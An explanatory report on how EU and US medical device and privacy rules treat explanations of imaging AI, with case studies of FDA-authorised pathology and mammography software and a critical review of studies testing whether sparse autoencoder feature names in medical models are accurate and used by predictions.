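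The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, already gives people a separate right to ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" when an organisation makes a significant decision about them solely by automated means. The Court of Justice of the European Union interpreted this phrase in February 2025, in case C-203/22.

The case began when a mobile phone company in Austria refused a customer a €10-a-month contract. An automated credit check had found the customer not creditworthy enough. The customer asked the credit agency, Dun & Bradstreet Austria, how it had reached this result.

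The Court ruled that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to the personal data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step in the calculation would be enough. The Court suggested that it might be enough to explain how far different personal data would have changed the result. If the agency thought an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it had to give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which would decide how much the customer could see.

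The words "actually applied" seem to rule out a plausible explanation unrelated to how the system reached its result. A list of active sparse autoencoder features would not be enough either, because a feature can be active without affecting the output. A removal test or a counterfactual image like those from SCALE would come closer to what the Court described. But a patient would also need to understand the explanation, and "less cribriform tissue would have lowered your grade" may mean little without a doctor's help.

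This right would rarely apply to medical imaging as currently practised, because a doctor normally examines the image and makes the decision. It could apply if a hospital let software clear biopsies as benign without a pathologist looking at them, and it might apply if a pathologist approved every result without really checking it. In an earlier case about the German credit agency SCHUFA (C-634/21), the Court held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it. A patient could argue the same about a tumour grade, although a court would have to decide whether the comparison holds.

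The GDPR also restricts such decisions when they use health data. The hospital would generally need the patient's explicit consent or a law that allows the decision for reasons of substantial public interest.

### How one hospital system compares with the Act

*The Bidirectional Relationship Between XAI and Regulation* (Hummel, Stenberg and colleagues, 2026) applies the Act to a system that was being developed by the company of two of the paper's five authors. The system is meant to help full intensive care units decide which patients can move to another ward. A neural network uses measurements such as heart rate and oxygen saturation to predict how much longer a patient will need intensive care and the patient's risks of death and readmission. A clinician then decides whom to move.

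The system explains its predictions with SHAP, a widely used method for estimating Shapley values, which Ghosh and colleagues used for mammogram features. In one example, a heatmap shows the five inputs that most affected the predicted length of stay over 14 hours. Colours show whether each value lengthened or shortened the predicted stay.

Hummel and colleagues link this explanation to three duties:

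- **Risk management (Article 9):** clinicians could use the explanation to question a prediction, which might reduce the risk that they accept it uncritically.
- **Transparency (Article 13):** the explanation could help clinicians interpret the output and decide how much to rely on it.
- **Human oversight (Article 14):** the explanation could help people monitor the system while it is in use.

These links are plausible, but they show only what an explanation could contribute. Hummel and colleagues interviewed clinicians and followed one on a ward round to learn what they needed, but they do not report testing whether the heatmaps improved clinicians' decisions. They call suitable explanations "crucial" for human oversight, a stronger claim than Article 14 makes, since it mentions interpretation tools only as an example. They also acknowledge that the Act sets no technical methods or thresholds,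 that clinicians cannot use SHAP to tell whether a prediction is right, and that developers could use explanations to make unsuitable systems look acceptable.

Their legal classification is also debatable. They consider it unclear whether the system is a medical device and conclude that it would not need a notified body. They instead treat it as high-risk under Annex III because it could affect who receives a healthcare service. Under that classification, the developer could do its own assessment of the system, the hospital would have to assess the system's effects on fundamental rights, and Article 86 could give patients a right to an explanation.

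However, the MDR usually puts software in class IIa or higher if it informs treatment decisions, and leaving intensive care changes a patient's treatment. If a regulator considered discharge from intensive care a treatment decision, a notified body would have to assess the system. The system could then be high-risk under both annexes of the AI Act, in which case the developer would follow the device assessment procedure.

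### What a tumour-grading device would need

Suppose that a company wants to sell a device that assigns Gleason patterns to prostate biopsies. Next to each grade, it shows a map of named features, such as cribriform glands, much as the system by Zafeiriou and colleagues could. The company has tested the device on slides from several hospitals, and its engineers can run removal tests. These three kinds of evidence would help with different duties:

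| Duty | Feature map | Performance data | Internal verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describe the general logic (Annex IV) | Could illustrate it | Little help | Can check whether the description is true |
| Document validation and testing (Annex IV) | Not enough | Essential | Useful addition |
| State accuracy and what affects it (Article 13) | Not enough | Essential | Can suggest which conditions to test |
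| Describe any explanation function (Article 13) | The function to describe | Can show how often the names are right | Can show whether the grade depends on the features |
| Help users interpret outputs (Articles 13 and 14) | May help | Shows what a score means in practice | Little direct help |
| Help users avoid over-reliance (Article 14) | May help or harm | Shows when errors are likely | Little direct help |
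| Achieve accuracy and robustness (Article 15) | Not enough | Essential | Can find hidden weaknesses |

If the device agreed with expert pathologists on 90% of slides from one scanner but only 75% from another, the company would have to report the difference and address the risk. The feature maps might look equally convincing for both scanners. The law doesn't require the company to find out why accuracy fell, and the company could restrict the device to the first scanner. But if removal tests showed that the grade depended on a feature that tracks the stain, the engineers might be able to fix the problem and sell the device to more hospitals.

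The company would not have to include the feature map, but if it did, it would have to describe the map accurately. Article 13 requires instructions to be "complete, correct and clear". Instructions that presented cribriform glands as the reason for a grade would be incorrect if removing that feature left the grade unchanged. The IVDR already prohibits companies from misleading users by claiming that a device has functions or properties it lacks. A more modest description, such as "this map highlights tissue that resembles cribriform glands", would require evidence only that the highlighting is accurate.

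The amended Act also makes it easier to check whether a feature tracks patients' ethnicity, as Ahsan and Wallace did for race in language models. Such checks require data that the GDPR normally protects strictly, but the Act allows developers to use it to detect and correct bias if this is strictly necessary, other data would not work, and they follow safeguards such as deleting the data afterwards.

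The disclosure rules might discourage some developers from looking for problems. If the company discovers that a stain affects its grades, it must disclose that limitation, while a competitor that never checked might have nothing to report. The Act partly addresses this by also requiring developers to disclose foreseeable risks. Pathologists have long known that stains differ between laboratories, so a company could hardly call that problem unforeseeable. It would have a better excuse for missing a shortcut that only a sparse autoencoder could have revealed.

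## What US regulators require developers to explain

US law gives some developers a strong reason to explain their software. If doctors can independently review the basis for its recommendations, the software may not count as a medical device, which would exempt it from device regulation. Software that analyses medical images doesn't qualify for this exemption, however good its explanations are. Developers of pathology, radiology and mammography models therefore have to satisfy the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices. The developers of Paige Prostate and Clairity Breast did so mainly with evidence of how well their software performed.

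### The independent-review test

Congress created the exemption in 2016. Under the U.S. Code, it applies to software that meets four conditions, which FDA calls criteria:

1. The software is not intended to acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test device, or a pattern or signal from equipment such as a heart monitor.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's record or a clinical guideline.
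3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It enables the professional to independently review the basis for those recommendations, so that the professional doesn't rely primarily on them when deciding about a patient.

FDA's current guidance on these criteria, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), is final, although FDA guidance generally makes recommendations rather than binding rules. FDA issued the revised guidance on 6 January 2026 and replaced it on 29 January to make a minor correction. FDA's commissioner, Marty Makary, presented the revision as a way to cut unnecessary regulation. The law firm Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) finds some helpful clarifications but no fundamental deregulatory shift.

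The fourth criterion requires less insight into a model than its wording might suggest. FDA recommends that developers state what the software is for, who should use it and which inputs it needs. They should also summarise in plain language how they developed the algorithm, how the algorithm performed in clinical studies and what data they used to develop it. For each patient, the software should flag problems such as missing data. A summary of the general method can be enough, and developers may take a different approach if professionals can still review the basis for a recommendation. FDA adds that it helps to show how the logic applied to the patient, for example by matching the patient's data to the criteria in a guideline.

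One of FDA's hypothetical examples fails only this criterion. A program suggests follow-up options after a woman's annual mammogram, using her medical record and the radiologist's written report. Its developer trained it on 100,000 cases from 10 clinical sites. FDA would still regulate it as a device because doctors can't find out which key variables influenced a recommendation, and the developer doesn't adequately disclose which information the program takes from the record or whether the training and test data were independent and representative.

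A developer who corrected these faults could presumably claim the exemption. If the program were a language model, removal tests on sparse features might help identify the key variables. Doctors would also have to understand the features, because FDA wants recommendations to be based on information the intended user can understand.

Even a perfect explanation would not exempt every text-based program. FDA considers that software for urgent, critical decisions fails the fourth criterion, because doctors are unlikely to have time to review the basis for its recommendations and are more prone to automation bias under pressure. The screen that Metzger and colleagues imagined, which would use features to explain a suggestion of acute heart failure, might well fail for this reason. Software that makes recommendations to patients or their carers isn't exempt either.

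### Why explanations cannot exempt image software

FDA defines medical images broadly. They include X-rays, CT scans, pathology slides and skin photographs. A picture taken for another purpose also counts if the software analyses it for a medical purpose.

Software that analyses any of these images fails the first criterion, so the quality of its explanation doesn't affect whether it is a device. FDA's examples include software that highlights abnormalities and assesses their severity, and software that counts cells on digital slides. Another program gives doctors a ranked list of possible diagnoses based on how an abnormality looks. FDA treats it as a device even though it leaves the choice to the doctor.

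The rule would still apply if software turned the image into text first. FDA describes a program that takes a radiologist's findings and drafts a summary with a recommended diagnosis for the radiologist to revise. FDA does not intend to enforce device requirements for such a program, but it would if the program also analysed the image to produce the findings. SAE-Rad analyses the image to write the findings section of a chest X-ray report. The prostate grading system of Zafeiriou and colleagues would also be a device if a company sold it for clinical use, because it computes its sparse features from a slide.

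A developer could split the work between two programs. The first would analyze the image and remain a device. The second would use the first program's results to suggest follow-up options, and it might qualify for the exemption because FDA accepts the results of a legally marketed image device as medical information. If the developer sold both functions as one product, the statute would let FDA assess how the exempt function affected the regulated one.

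### What transparency means for a device

Developers face different expectations about explanation once their software is a device. In June 2024, FDA, Health Canada and the UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) set out joint principles, which FDA and MHRA each published as *Transparency for Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices* (2024). The principles are considerations for good practice and create no legal duties.

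The agencies define transparency as the degree to which developers clearly communicate appropriate information about a device to the people who need it. That information covers the device's intended use, development, performance and, "when available", its logic. Logic means information about how the device reached an output or the basis for a decision. Explainability is the degree to which someone can explain that logic in a way a person can understand.

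FDA and its partners consider a model's logic worth providing when it is available and easy to understand, because it helps people assess an output critically. Sparse autoencoders often meet only one of these conditions. Bouzid and colleagues' autoencoder has too many active features for a radiologist to follow, while SAE-Rad's readable paragraphs can include material that didn't come from the X-ray. The principles include no method for testing whether an explanation matches what the model computed.

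Much of the other recommended information concerns performance and its limits, including known biases, confidence intervals and patient groups that were scarce in the training data. The agencies also suggest targeted warnings, for example when an input has certain characteristics. If a feature responds to tissue folds, a developer could use it to warn a pathologist that a slide may be unreliable. The feature would have to detect folds accurately, but it wouldn't have to explain the diagnosis.

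In January 2025, FDA also published draft guidance on what developers of AI-enabled device software should include in an application. It covers the user interface and labelling separately from the model's description, validation and monitoring after sale. The draft was open to comment and was not binding. FDA may since have issued a final version, which could differ.

### Paige Prostate: one point on a slide

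FDA announced Paige Prostate as the first AI software designed to identify the area of a digital prostate biopsy slide most likely to contain cancer. It reviewed the software through its De Novo route, which is for types of device with no equivalent on the market. Under this route, FDA sets "special controls", requirements that later devices of the same type must also meet.

The pathologist first reviews the whole slide and reaches a view, then turns on the software. According to FDA's decision summary, which the regulatory consultancy Innolitics reproduces, the software labels the slide as suspicious or not suspicious and, if it is suspicious, marks the single point with the highest likelihood of cancer. It doesn't give a Gleason grade or name any tissue structure. The pathologist can see where to look again, but not which features of the tissue led the model to flag the slide.

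Paige, the developer, tested the software alone on 728 slides, each from a different patient. It detected 94.5% of the 311 slides with cancer and correctly cleared 94.0% of the 417 benign ones. To count as a detection, the point had to fall close enough to an area that pathologists marked as cancer. Eight slides that the software labelled correctly counted as misses because it put the point in the wrong place. FDA therefore had evidence that the location was accurate as well as the label.

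There were also 25 false alarms, which the summary attributes to blurred areas, pen marks and other artefacts. Internal verification could have tested whether the model responded to pen marks, much as Sun and colleagues looked for features representing blur. FDA authorised the device based on its error rates and did not report any such test.

In another study, 16 pathologists read 527 slides without the software and then immediately read each one again with it. A response counted as positive if the pathologist diagnosed cancer or deferred the decision to get more information. Average sensitivity rose from 89.5% to 96.8%, a gain of 7.3 percentage points (95% confidence interval 3.9 to 11.4). Specificity rose by 1.1 points, which was not statistically significant. The gain in sensitivity varied among pathologists from 0.6 to 24.0 points, and averaged 8.0 for the 14 generalists and 2.9 for the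 two specialists.

When pathologists stopped missing cancer on a slide, they usually changed their reading from "no cancer" to "defer" rather than to a diagnosis of cancer. The software's effect is also hard to separate from that of a second look, because no group reread the slides without the software. FDA expected a substantially smaller benefit per patient, because patients usually have several biopsies and pathologists can normally order extra stains. Still, the study provided direct evidence of what pathologists did with the software's output.

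### Clairity Breast: a percentage

FDA (2025) authorised Clairity Breast on 30 May, under the name Allix5. The software uses a screening mammogram to estimate a woman's five-year risk of breast cancer. Applied Radiology's *FDA Clears First AI Tool to Predict 5-Year Breast Cancer Risk* (2025), a news release, describes it as identifying subtle patterns that people may not be able to see. If so, there may be no familiar finding that the software could report.

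The software sends a percentage to the hospital's information system and has no user interface of its own. FDA's decision summary mentions no heatmap or list of findings, but the output includes cautions about scores above 5% and patients with breast implants.

The developer tested the software on 77,511 past examinations of 44,112 patients at five US sites that had supplied no training data. The AUROC was 0.70, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.69 to 0.72. FDA required the lower end of this interval to be at least 0.64, a goal based on traditional risk models. When the developer excluded women who already had cancer at the time of the mammogram, the AUROC fell to 0.66, so part of the software's measured performance came from these existing cancers.

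The study also tested calibration, or whether the predicted percentages match how often cancer occurs. The overall results passed, but among women without current cancer, the highest-scoring tenth had an average predicted risk of 8.65% and an observed risk of 5.73%. FDA reasoned that this overestimate might not greatly affect care, since guidelines typically recommend extra screening or prevention at much lower risks, such as 1.7% or 3%.

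The developer did not demonstrate acceptable calibration for Asian patients, women under 50, women of 65 and over, or women with implants. For Black patients, the score passed the formal tests, but those tests included women with current cancer. When these women were excluded, the AUROC was 0.63 and the score did not pass the calibration test. This matters because FDA considered the benefits and harms of the score greater for women without current cancer. Convincing explanations of individual scores would not have revealed the problem.

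No doctors took part in the main study, so it cannot show whether they make better decisions with the score. The FDA accepted evidence about the software's predictions, tests of whether the score stayed stable when the image changed slightly, and a plan to monitor performance after sale.

### Did authorisation depend on explanation?

The special controls for the two types of device show what FDA wanted developers to communicate to users and what it wanted to examine itself:

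| Subject | What users receive in the labelling | What the developer must prepare for FDA |
|---|---|---|
| Model description | For Paige's type, the algorithm and software architecture | For both types, a description of the algorithm; for Paige's type, also its development and datasets |
| Validation | A summary of methods and results, including relevant subgroups | Detailed evidence of accuracy and reproducibility |
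| Limitations | Situations or patients for which the device may not work as expected | Tests on data that represent intended use, including difficult cases for Paige's type |
| Monitoring | For Clairity's type, current performance | For Clairity's type, a plan to detect changes in performance and identify their sources |

None of these requirements expressly obliges developers to identify which internal features produced a particular result. The model descriptions might cover some of the internals, and a sparse autoencoder could help a developer find out why performance had changed. For another new type of device, which predicts the course of a cancer from pathology images, Innolitics' *ArteraAI Breast* lists a requirement to give users the information they need to interpret outputs. This requirement resembles the EU AI Act's rule on interpreting outputs, but developers might meet it by clearly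 explaining what each risk estimate means.

Neither decision summary mentions a sparse autoencoder. That is unsurprising for Paige Prostate, which FDA authorised in 2021, before researchers had started using the method in medicine. Clairity applied later, in September 2024. The summaries are shorter than the applications behind them, so either developer could have done internal tests that the public can't see. The two summaries show that a company can get an imaging model authorised without explaining individual predictions, but they don't establish what FDA has accepted for other devices.

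Adding an explanation could even create more work for the developer. The special controls for Paige's type of device call for studies of outputs such as image overlays and heatmaps. If a company displayed a map of cribriform glands, FDA could reasonably ask how often the map was right, as it did for Paige's single point. A map would pose a different problem for Clairity's type of device, whose labelling must include a warning that the output is not intended to guide the interpretation of images. Radiologists might look for cancer in an area because it was highlighted, and the company might then need authorisation for that use.

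## Do the names fit what the features respond to?

If a developer shows a pathologist a map labelled "cribriform glands", the highlighted tissue should contain cribriform glands, and the map shouldn't miss many of those on the slide. Most checks of feature names focus on whether the highlighted tissue matches the name. They differ mainly in whether they rely on a pathologist, another AI model or a measurement of the tissue itself to judge the match.

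### Asking pathologists

Hossain, Bell and colleagues (2026) built *Histoscope*, an open-source tool for inspecting sparse features, and tested it with two pathologists in a blinded study. They trained a TopK autoencoder on UNI embeddings of colorectal tissue. According to the model card, mnhcorp's *Histoscope UNI/SPIDER TopK SAE*, the autoencoder has 49,152 features, 250 of them active on each patch, and should not be used for clinical decisions.

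The pathologists looked at a panel for each feature and judged 82% of the panels monosemantic. They agreed with the tool on all 50 features it had labelled monosemantic. But they judged 32 of the 38 features it had labelled polysemantic to be monosemantic.

These two groups add up to 88 panels, of which 82 (93%) passed. An overall rate of 82% therefore implies that there were other panels, which did much worse. The simplest total that fits is 100, with none of the other 12 panels judged monosemantic. If those 12 were controls made of unrelated patches, the result is reassuring, because it would show that the pathologists weren't accepting everything. If they were real features that the tool couldn't classify, then 18 of 100 features failed, rather than 6 of 88.

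The tool got so many features wrong because it evaluated them by diagnostic class. It used AUPRC, the area under a precision-recall curve. To calculate this for cancer, for example, we sort all patches from the feature's strongest activation to its weakest and work down the list. At each point, precision is the share of patches so far that are cancer, and recall is the share of all cancer patches found so far. The area is 1 if every cancer patch comes before every non-cancer patch.

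Suppose a dataset has 100 patches each of normal tissue, polyps and cancer, and a feature responds to pools of mucus, which appear in 40 patches of each kind. All 120 patches that activate the feature show mucus, so a pathologist would call it monosemantic. But only 40 of them are cancer, so the feature's precision for cancer is one third, no better than picking patches at random. Its precision is the same for normal tissue and polyps. Hossain and colleagues found that most of the misjudged features also captured a tissue pattern that occurs in several diagnoses.

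The tool's labels agreed with the pathologists on 56 of the 88 panels (64%), while labeling every feature monosemantic would have matched their judgment on 82. The pathologists judged all 50 high-selectivity features monosemantic, so a developer could use high selectivity to choose features worth showing, but low selectivity is a poor reason to discard one.

Passing shows only that a feature has some recognisable theme. Two pathologists could agree that a set of patches belongs together and still disagree about what to call it. The study also covered about 0.2% of the features.

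Naming a feature is harder with pathology images than with most photographs. Kim and colleagues say that the patches that activate a feature most strongly are often not enough to name it, because the tissue is complex and the differences that matter for diagnosis can be subtle. If every patch in a panel contains tumour cells, lymphocytes and fibrous tissue, the feature could be responding to any of the three. So they also had pathologists check names against images redrawn with one feature turned up.

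### Asking another model

Pathologists can't review tens of thousands of features, so developers often have a language model write the names, as Abdulaal and colleagues did for SAE-Rad. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning*, Wesp, Holland and colleagues had a model both write and check the names. They used 909,873 two-dimensional images from 1,844 CT and MRI scans and trained autoencoders on embeddings from BiomedParse, a model built for medical images, and DINOv3, a general-purpose model.

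For each feature, they took the 20 images that activated it most and picked five that differed as much as possible. MedGemma 27B, Google's medical model for images and text, wrote a description from these five images and their metadata, including scan type, anatomy shown and patient demographics. In a separate call, MedGemma received the same images with five descriptions, the feature's own and four from other features, and ranked them by how well they fitted the images.

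The true description ranked first for 83 of 100 DINOv3 features and 70 of 100 BiomedParse features, compared with about 20 in each set by guessing. However, the test was easy in several ways.

Wesp and colleagues named only the 100 top-scoring features in each model. They scored features by whether their ten strongest images showed the same organs and few different ones. In each model, more than 3,500 features had strongest images that matched in organs more closely than random images did, so the test covered under 3% of even the promising features.

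The wrong descriptions were also random. A feature that responds to kidneys might have the description "axial CT of the upper abdomen", which is true of all five images and would easily beat descriptions of knees and brains, although it misses what the feature responds to. A harder test would use descriptions of features with similar images, such as ones for the liver or spleen. MedGemma also judged only the images that the description came from, and none on which the feature was inactive, so the test can't show whether the description predicts when the feature will be active.

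No clinician rated the descriptions, a step Wesp and colleagues call a key part of future work. Their scans also exclude cases of disease, so the names mostly describe anatomy and how the scan was taken. A doctor looking for reasons behind a diagnosis would need names that describe signs of disease.

They did try the names on a practical task. A language model read a request for abdominal CT images of an elderly patient and chose features whose descriptions matched, and the system then retrieved images that activated those features. It found abdominal CT images with DINOv3 but returned chest images with BiomedParse, which had no feature specific to abdominal CT. Matching the patient's age remained unsolved. This was a single request, but it tests the names in a way that ranking descriptions does not, because a bad name leads to the wrong images.

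*MedSAE* used a tougher check on chest X-rays. MedGemma named features of the image model MedCLIP from X-rays that strongly activated them. It then received each name with a mixture of X-rays, half of which activated the feature, and had to pick out those that matched the name. Random guessing would be 50% accurate. The paper lists 21 features with an accuracy of about 70% or more, compared with two of MedCLIP's own units.

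However, the autoencoder had 8,192 features and MedCLIP has only 512 units. Assuming that the researchers tested every one, about 0.4% passed in both cases, leaving out the 30% of features that were inactive. (They removed duplicate names, so the autoencoder's true share may be a little higher.) The gain on their other measure was also modest. They calculated how widely each unit's correlations spread over the medical labels, and the average entropy fell from 2.38 to 2.25 bits, which is like going from an even spread over 5.2 findings to one over 4.8.

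Some names are also more detailed than the test can support. Four of the 21 describe a right-sided pleural effusion, two of them with "loculations" (pockets of trapped fluid), one with lung opacity and one with pulmonary oedema. For each of these, MedGemma could sort the X-rays fairly well by checking only for fluid on the right.

A balanced test also makes a name seem to fit better than it does, because most features are rarely active. In MedSAE, features were active on an average of 0.20% of X-rays, or 20 in 10,000. Suppose a name is 75% accurate both for X-rays that activate the feature and for those that don't. It would fit 15 of those 20 X-rays, but also 2,495 of the other 9,980. Of the 2,510 X-rays that fit the name, only 15 (0.6%) would activate the feature. Some of the rest would be MedGemma's mistakes. Others might really show the named finding, which would mean the feature missed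 them.

### What an untrained network can pass

A network with random weights has learned nothing about medicine, so any test it passes can't be evidence that features have medical meaning. Wesp and colleagues ran this control by training autoencoders on embeddings from an untrained copy of BiomedParse. The ranges below cover the 32 autoencoder settings they tried for each model:

| Image model | Share of variance reconstructed | AUROC on anatomy tasks | Organ-consistency score |
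|---|---|---|---|
| BiomedParse | 0.890–0.941 | up to about 0.82 | 0.036–0.394 |
| DINOv3 | 0.649–0.841 | up to about 0.85 | 0.356–0.714 |
| BiomedParse with random weights | 0.587–0.915 | 0.606–0.651 | 0.038–0.202 |

(The AUROCs for the trained models follow from the share of the original embeddings' performance that the best autoencoders kept, 90.2% of 0.907 and 93.0% of 0.912.)

At some settings, the autoencoder reconstructed the random network's embeddings more accurately than it reconstructed DINOv3's at any setting. This is possible because a random network still applies the same calculation to every image, so similar images usually get similar embeddings, and an autoencoder can exploit those regularities. But the resulting features were of little use for identifying the anatomy in an image, with an AUROC not far above the 0.5 expected from chance. An autoencoder can therefore describe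 an embedding well even if the embedding contains almost nothing a doctor would care about.

Wesp and colleagues say the untrained network's organ-consistency scores fall well below those of both trained models. This is clearly true for DINOv3, but BiomedParse's range of scores overlaps with the untrained network's, so with some settings its features were no more consistent.

Unfortunately, they left the random network out of the naming test because they judged that its features lacked semantic structure. I expect many of those features would fail, but the test was meant to check whether they do.

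The images that most activate a random feature might all be bright slices through the chest, and MedGemma could describe those and recognise its description among four random ones. BiomedParse's 70 would mean very little if 60 of 100 random features also passed, but it would be much stronger evidence if only 20 did.

### Comparing features with cells and genes

Researchers can compare features with a separate measurement so that they don't rely on anyone's reading of the images. Le and colleagues did this in 2024 with counts of different cell types. Their follow-up, *Evaluating the Utility of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting a Pathology Foundation Model* (2025), again found that individual features correlated strongly with the number of plasma cells or lymphocytes in a patch. The cell-related features also appeared on a dataset from outside the original domain, but not in a model trained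 on natural images.

A correlation includes patches where the feature is weak or inactive, which a panel of strong examples leaves out. It can still mislead when two things occur together. Plasma cells and lymphocytes both gather in inflamed tissue, so a feature that responds to inflammation in general would correlate with both counts and might be named after either. Le and colleagues say that more work is needed to achieve complete monosemanticity.

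Vilars, Trinh and colleagues (2026) addressed this problem in *A Gene Informed Benchmark for BioScoring of Pathology Foundation Models*. Their benchmark, BioScore, uses 27 tissue sections from 13 organs, each with an ordinary stained image and a map of which genes were active where. Plasma cells, for example, appear where the genes *MZB1*, *JCHAIN* and *SDC1* are unusually active together. The researchers defined 52 such cell identities from published lists of marker genes, and a pathologist checked that the resulting maps made sense on the tissue.

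They trained a sparse autoencoder on each image model's embeddings without using the gene data, then clustered its features into 3,000 groups. For each cell identity $s$, they looked for the group $g$ with the highest quality score:

$$Q(g,s) = \rho(g,s) - 3\,U(g,s)$$

Here $\rho(g,s)$ is the correlation between the group's activity and the identity's gene map, and $U$ is a penalty for also following other identities:

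$$U(g,s) = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{s'} \max\bigl(0,\ \rho(g,s') - \rho(s,s')\,\rho(g,s)\bigr)^2}$$

The sum runs over the $n$ other identities that share tissue with $s$. The product inside it is the correlation with $s'$ that we would expect if the group followed only $s$. Suppose a group's correlation with plasma cells is 0.6, and the correlation between the plasma cell and B cell maps is 0.5. If the group followed only plasma cells, its correlation with B cells should be 0.3. If it is actually 0.5, the excess is 0.2. If $n$ is 25 and no other identity has an excess, $U$ is 0.04 and the score falls from 0.60 to 0.48.

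The penalty noticeably affects which group gets which name. Without it, the 52 identities matched only 34 to 43 different groups, so several identities shared a group. With it, they matched 46 to 51.

All eight pathology models scored higher (0.299 to 0.371) than the three natural-image models (0.214 to 0.232), which suggests that the features reflect something learned from tissue. A group in Virchow2 had a correlation of 0.81 with ovarian carcinoma cells, and groups in three other pathology models reached 0.66 to 0.71 for the hormone-producing islet cells of the pancreas. But for mast cells and one type of natural killer cell, the pathology models' average correlation was only 0.02 to 0.04, so the name "mast cells" would probably be a poor fit for a feature in any of these models.

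Vilars and colleagues also trained a supervised model to predict 27 of the gene maps directly from each embedding. Its average correlations were 0.33 to 0.54, compared with 0.21 to 0.37 for the best feature groups. The embeddings therefore often contain more information about a cell type than any one group of features captures. Since a correlation of 0.37 accounts for only about 14% of the variation, a map of such a group would be a rough guide to where the cells are.

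BioScore starts with a cell type and searches for a matching group, so it gives no information about the thousands of groups that match none of the 52 cell types. It also chooses the best of 3,000 candidates and scores it on the same tissue, which probably raises the scores a little. A gene map of cell types can't confirm a name for tissue architecture, such as "cribriform glands". Checking that name would still require outlines drawn by pathologists, like those Zafeiriou and colleagues used.

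### When a feature misses what it is named after

A name can fit every strong example while the feature stays silent on most other instances of the same thing. Suppose 100 of 1,000 biopsy slides contain cribriform glands, and a feature with that name gives these results:

| | Glands present | Glands absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature active | 40 | 2 | 42 |
| Feature silent | 60 | 898 | 958 |
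| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The feature is active on 42 slides, and 40 of them have cribriform glands, a precision of 95%. A pathologist who checked the ten slides that activate it most strongly would probably approve the name. But the feature is inactive on 60 of the 100 slides with cribriform glands, so its recall is only 40%.

A blank map is weak evidence that a slide contains no cribriform glands. It lowers the chance that they are present only from 10% to 6.3% (60/958). At a referral hospital where half the slides contain these glands, the chance after a blank map from the same feature would be about 38%. A pathologist who took a blank map to mean that the glands were absent might overlook a reason to assign Gleason pattern 4.

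In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) measured how common this problem is in a language model. They define a feature's sensitivity as the probability that it activates on text similar to the examples that activate it. For each feature, they gave GPT-4.1-mini 15 activating examples and had it write ten new ones, then counted how many activated the feature. They left out the feature's description so that a bad description couldn't make a sensitive feature look insensitive.

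Of 1,347 features that scored at least 0.9 on a standard test of interpretability, 82 (about 6%) had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, so they missed at least half of the new examples even though their names seemed excellent, and 23 of these had a sensitivity of 0.2 or less. To check whether the new texts were at fault, people compared 62 texts that had failed to activate a feature with that feature's real examples, without knowing which were which. They rated 79% of the 62 texts indistinguishable from the real examples, almost the same as the 83% for real examples themselves.

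The problem may be larger or smaller than Tian and colleagues measured, because they could test only 2,061 of the 10,000 features they sampled. They left out rare features, which may matter most in medicine, and features that stopped responding when an example was shortened. These exclusions probably favoured simple, common concepts.

One known cause is feature absorption. If an autoencoder has a general feature for mathematics and a specific one for algebra, the sparsity limit favors using only the specific one on a passage about algebra, so the general feature stays inactive on text that is clearly mathematical. A chest X-ray autoencoder could do the same with "pleural effusion" and "loculated right-sided effusion". A radiologist who saw that the general feature was inactive might conclude that there was no fluid, when the X-ray had activated the more specific feature instead.

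In tests on Gemma 2 2B, larger autoencoders had lower sensitivity, averaging 0.92 to 0.94 with about 65,000 features and 0.85 to 0.87 with about a million. Sensitivity was higher when more features were active at once. This creates a trade-off for displays meant for doctors. A short list of active features is easier to read, but each feature on it is more likely to fail to activate when it should.

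Experts can't detect this by reviewing only strong examples, however many of them take part. The developer needs images in which someone has marked the finding whether or not the feature responded, and has to count how often the feature missed it. BioScore's gene maps serve this purpose for some cell types. They reveal at least one likely case of the problem, in an ovarian section where the matching group in the model Phikon-v2 was active in too few places to follow the tumour. For tissue architecture, a developer could use pathologists' outlines and report the share of outlined glands that the feature finds. If it found 40% of them, the display could show "cribriform glands detected" when the feature is active, but it shouldn't show "none" when the feature is inactive.

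## Do predictions depend on the named features?

Even if a map marks every cribriform gland on a slide, it doesn't show that the model used those glands to choose a grade. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (Liu and Deng, 2026) makes the same point about language models. A description based on the inputs that activate a feature can't specify what would change if someone suppressed that feature.

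Nakka removed a small set of strong features from a mammogram classifier as a group, which showed that the classifier needed something in the set but not which features it needed. Zafeiriou and colleagues ran a more informative test on their prostate grading system because they removed features that already had names and compared the effect with that of removing random ones.

### One set of features, two outputs

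The pathologists whose outlines supplied the names often disagreed, so Zafeiriou and colleagues trained the system to predict what share of the three readers had marked a given architecture in each area of tissue. A penalty limited how many features each prediction could use. The training linked 24 features to cribriform glands, 17 to poorly formed and fused glands, 16 to well-formed glands, 15 to cords, 12 to solid groups and 5 to comedonecrosis (dead tissue inside a tumour). Some features are linked to more than one architecture, so the total is 69 different features out of 2,048. Grouped by Gleason pattern, 16 are linked to pattern 3, 34 to pattern 4 and 20 to pattern 5.

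The system uses the same set of feature strengths for the maps and the grade. It draws the cribriform map by scaling the strengths of the 24 cribriform features and adding them up for each area. To grade the slide, five neural networks take all 2,048 strengths, named and unnamed, as input, and the system averages their probabilities for each pattern. It marks a pattern as present wherever the average exceeds a threshold, then applies a fixed rule to these results to determine the grade.

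With this design, the map and the grade are computed from the same numbers, but the grading networks could still have learned not to use any of the 69 named features.

### Removing the named features

Zafeiriou and colleagues removed the named features for one pattern at a time and counted how many calls for that pattern remained on 506 test slides. On 100 of those slides, they also removed the 20 matched random sets of unnamed features.

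| Gleason pattern | Features removed | Change in calls, 506 slides | Change in calls, 100 slides | Range for random sets, 100 slides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 16 | −97.6% | −97.8% | −9.5% to +11.1% |
| 4 | 34 | −48.7% | −54.4% | −8.3% to +11.9% |
| 5 | 20 | −89.9% | −88.0% | −14.9% to +31.1% |

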